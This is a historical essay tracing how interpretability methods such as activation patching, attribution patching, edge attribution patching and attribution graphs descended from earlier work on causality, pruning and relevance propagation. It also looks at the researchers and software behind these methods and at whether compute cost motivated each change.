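The origins of activation patching are well documented. Yonatan Belinkov co-authored both Vig and colleagues' paper and Meng and colleagues' causal tracing paper. Nanda calls the Vig paper the earliest work he has seen that resembles activation patching, and says that Pearl heavily inspired the paper. He first learned of the technique as causal tracing, which heavily inspired attribution patching.

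Syed and colleagues list Geiger's interchange interventions as another name for activation patching. That shows the two are equivalent, but not that one came from the other. Geiger's 2021 paper appeared a year after Vig's and also drew on the theory of causal models, so it seems more likely that both developed from that theory in parallel than that Geiger reinvented Vig's method.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are also an example of what the causality literature sometimes calls preemption, as Mueller and colleagues note. The name movers normally produce the answer, but because the backup heads can take over, the answer does not depend on the name movers by Lewis's second condition. The backup heads surprised Wang and colleagues, which suggests that they rediscovered preemption by experiment.

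### Gradient times activation

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient. If the replacement value is zero, the change is simply minus the activation:

estimated effect = (0 − a) · ∇L = −a · ∇L

In 2016, Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues chose which parts of an image classifier to prune by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The size of this product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig used an equivalent score for attention heads in 2019. Attribution patching generalises the formula by replacing the zero with the activation's value on a second prompt.

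In his account of related work, Nanda names integrated gradients as his favourite gradient method and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as an earlier use of attribution on hidden activations. He does not mention pruning or relevance propagation, and he says he had not come across work that used gradients specifically to approximate patching. His colleague Chris Olah first suggested trying gradient approximations.

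This evidence suggests that attribution patching inherited the general approach and reinvented the pruning formula. The reinvention is uncertain because Nanda calls his overview brief and incomplete. The formula is also a first-order Taylor expansion, which anyone wanting a quick estimate of a unit's effect might write down. His variant without a corrupted prompt, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, is the pruning formula applied to attention weights.

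Integrated gradients reduces to attribution patching when the corrupted activation is the baseline and the researcher takes only one gradient, at the baseline. Marks and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues in EAP-IG, averaged the gradient over several points, restoring a step that Nanda had left out to save compute.

Syed and colleagues did connect their work to pruning. They cite Michel, Levy and Neubig, and report results for circuits of every size, as Conmy and colleagues had done when they compared a pruning score with ACDC. They also note that developers usually prune a network to make it faster, whereas circuit search slows it down. This difference in purpose is smaller for older work, since researchers around 1990 were already pruning networks until they were small enough to interpret by hand, according to Mueller and colleagues' survey.

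Relevance propagation entered this literature by citation in 2025, when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used its rules in place of the gradient in attribution patching. They note that the simplest rule for linear layers is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. Nanda, who invented attribution patching, is a coauthor of the paper, though his own write-up of the method had not mentioned relevance propagation.

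### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues credit their treatment of attention to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in 2021 by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. That paper separated the question of what a transformer does given its attention patterns from the question of why its heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues say it also discussed an extension to MLP layers that is essentially their own approach. They inherited the method along with a known gap, since it doesn't answer the second question. The 2021 paper had proposed answering that question by studying the QK part of each head, and Kamath and colleagues later took up this proposal.

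Nanda similarly proposed stopping gradients at the attention patterns in his 2023 write-up. He also suggested treating the divisors in layer normalisation as constants, which he considered principled only if the model does not use normalisation to compute anything important. Attribution graphs use both techniques.

Nanda's 2023 proposal probably belongs to the same line of descent. He worked with Elhage at Anthropic in early 2022 and later co-wrote the transcoder paper of Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as that paper's, and they thank Nanda for reviewing their draft. This doesn't show that they took the idea from his proposal, and they had a more direct source in their own team's work.

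Researchers in relevance propagation reached the same two approximations for a different reason. They want the relevance scores at each layer to add up to the same total. An attention head's output depends on its inputs both directly and through the attention weights, and correlations between the two can change that total. RelP therefore holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit these rules to earlier work on relevance propagation, so the field seems to have reached them independently.

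### Circuits as features joined by weights

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. They studied vision models, in which many neurons seemed to represent meaningful visual concepts. The general approach has a much older precedent. Mueller and colleagues regard the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation as arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, because it examined every weight and activation of a small network to find the algorithm the network had learned.

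This is harder in language models, because their neurons are often polysemantic and attention makes the connection between two units depend on the prompt. Researchers kept the word "circuit" but used it for subgraphs of attention heads and MLPs, and measured the edges by intervention.

Nanda distinguishes specific explanations, which cover a component's behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, from general ones, which would predict its behaviour on any text. Patching requires a choice of clean and corrupted prompts, so it tends to produce specific explanations rather than general ones. In his view, the work on curve detectors in vision models came closest to a general explanation.

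One head in the four-layer model used to study the Docstring task acts as an induction head in one part of the circuit and as a previous token head in another. Researchers who had seen only the first role might have called it an induction head, but it does badly on repeated random tokens, the usual test for induction heads.

Ameisen and colleagues say that they and other recent researchers are "making a return to discovering connections between interpretable components". They name Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues as the closest work to their own. Olah and Shan Carter co-wrote both the 2020 paper and "Circuit Tracing". The return is incomplete because Olah's weights were the same for every input, whereas an attribution graph depends on the attention patterns of one prompt.

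Nanda had anticipated part of this return. He suggested estimating edges between directions in "some overcomplete basis", a set with more directions than the activation has dimensions, which a future method might find. A year later, Marks and colleagues estimated effects on sparse autoencoder features, which form such a set. Can Rager worked on both that project and EAP. Nanda also expected end-to-end circuits to be hard to find in a model of 100 or more layers, so he proposed using an internal activation as the metric and tracing back from it. Attribution graphs are built this way, with a backward pass from each feature's input.

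### Pairs of prompts

A prompt pair serves as a control. Nanda points out that on an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small probably also runs circuits that detect English text, recognise names and identify the second clause. A well-chosen pair cancels most of these out. However, researchers have to write the pairs, and it helps if the tokens line up.

In their paper on the circuit-tracer library, Hanna and colleagues stress that users need only one prompt to build an attribution graph, where earlier methods required a dataset and a metric. By default, the library traces back from the ten most probable next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95 percent of the probability. It keeps the earlier comparison between two answers as an option by letting users trace the difference between two logits, for which Hanna and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues.

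Ameisen and colleagues reused the comparison between two prompts when they looked for suppressed features with the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin prompts. Their second prompt supplies candidate features, because a feature that is inactive on one prompt may be active on the other, whereas in activation patching it supplies a value to insert. They expect the strategy to be important in future circuit analysis, but concede that having to guess which inactive features matter reduces the benefit of exploring without a hypothesis. They knew the older design, since they review the literature on activation patching.

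### The people and the software

A fairly small group of researchers worked on several of these methods in turn. Nanda began attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, when the interpretability team included Olah, Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Tristan Hume. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI paper, led the work on ACDC and co-wrote the EAP paper. He also gave feedback on Nanda's write-up of attribution patching, in which Nanda hoped the method would be useful for ACDC.

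EAP put that hope into practice. It began at a hackathon at ARENA, a training programme that introduced participants to interpretability. According to Syed and colleagues, Syed and Rager proposed the combination and built the prototypes, and Conmy advised them to score edges rather than nodes. Nanda's write-up had already described the edge version, so the idea of scoring edges was probably inherited too.

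Michael Hanna worked first on methods based on heads and later on methods based on features. He and Alexandre Variengien, who also worked on the IOI paper, helped write the study that found the Greater-Than circuit. Hanna then led the work on EAP-IG. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), he and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, and the graphs for Gemma use transcoders from the existing Gemma Scope project.

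Ideas also spread between these projects through software. Nanda wrote his attribution patching code with TransformerLens, a library he created. It lets researchers use functions called hooks to read or overwrite any activation during a run. Hooks can also stop gradients. If a researcher reruns the same prompt and replaces an activation with its stored value from the first run, the output stays the same, but backpropagation can no longer pass through that point. Researchers can therefore use hooks both for patching and for freezing attention.

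By default, circuit-tracer holds a model and its transcoders in an object that extends the main TransformerLens model class. Hanna and colleagues note that users can therefore perform any intervention on it that TransformerLens allows.

Such tools also influence what people study. Mueller and colleagues argue that TransformerLens encouraged research on heads, neurons and whole layers because its standard interface supports interventions on them directly. Libraries such as NNsight make it easier to add new parts to a model, and so to study learned directions. Circuit-tracer lets researchers use the TransformerLens interface on learned features too, if someone has trained the transcoders.

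### Was cost the reason for each change?

Most of the new methods need at least as much compute as the ones they replaced, so the need to save compute probably didn't drive the whole sequence.

| Change | Compute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching by hand to ACDC | More | Less manual work |
| Activation patching to attribution patching | Far less | Cost |
| ACDC to EAP | Far less | Cost |
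| Single gradients to integrated gradients | More | Accuracy |
| Heads and neurons to sparse features | More, because of training | Readable units |
| Per-layer to cross-layer transcoders | More per feature | Simpler graphs |

Two of the changes were made to reduce compute. Ameisen and colleagues write that attribution patching was developed because patching takes so much compute. Nanda gives the same reason for his method, as do Syed and colleagues for theirs.

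Researchers moved to learned features for a different reason, which was to make the results easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues object that activation patching, path patching and related techniques generally do not provide interpretable edge weights, meaning linear ones. Automated searches find important components and connections but don't show what the components do, and heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across different texts. These problems would remain even if patching took no compute. Ameisen and colleagues were willing to spend the compute to train cross-layer transcoders first because it made the results more readable.

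Mueller and colleagues add a mathematical reason, which they call the more difficult disadvantage of exhaustive search. Researchers can test every neuron or head because there are finitely many, but an activation space contains infinitely many directions, so no amount of compute is enough to patch them all. The usual solution is to train a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, that reduces the directions to a finite list.

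They also advise considering compute and purpose separately when choosing a method. They recommend starting with unsupervised methods that learn fine-grained units if a researcher wants to explain a behaviour, has no strong hypothesis and faces no limits on compute. If the aim is only to locate a behaviour, searching over heads, neurons or layers may be enough.

Compute requirements still influenced how researchers built feature circuits. Hanna and colleagues recount that early methods set each active feature to zero in turn, which took one forward pass per feature and a lot of compute even for small models. Gradient estimates were faster but less accurate, and transcoder circuits then made exact edge weights efficient to compute.

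These are the published reasons, and they may be tidier than the actual decisions were. The belief that neurons were too hard to use may also have rested partly on poor comparisons, which Arora and colleagues corrected after Ameisen and colleagues had adopted learned features.
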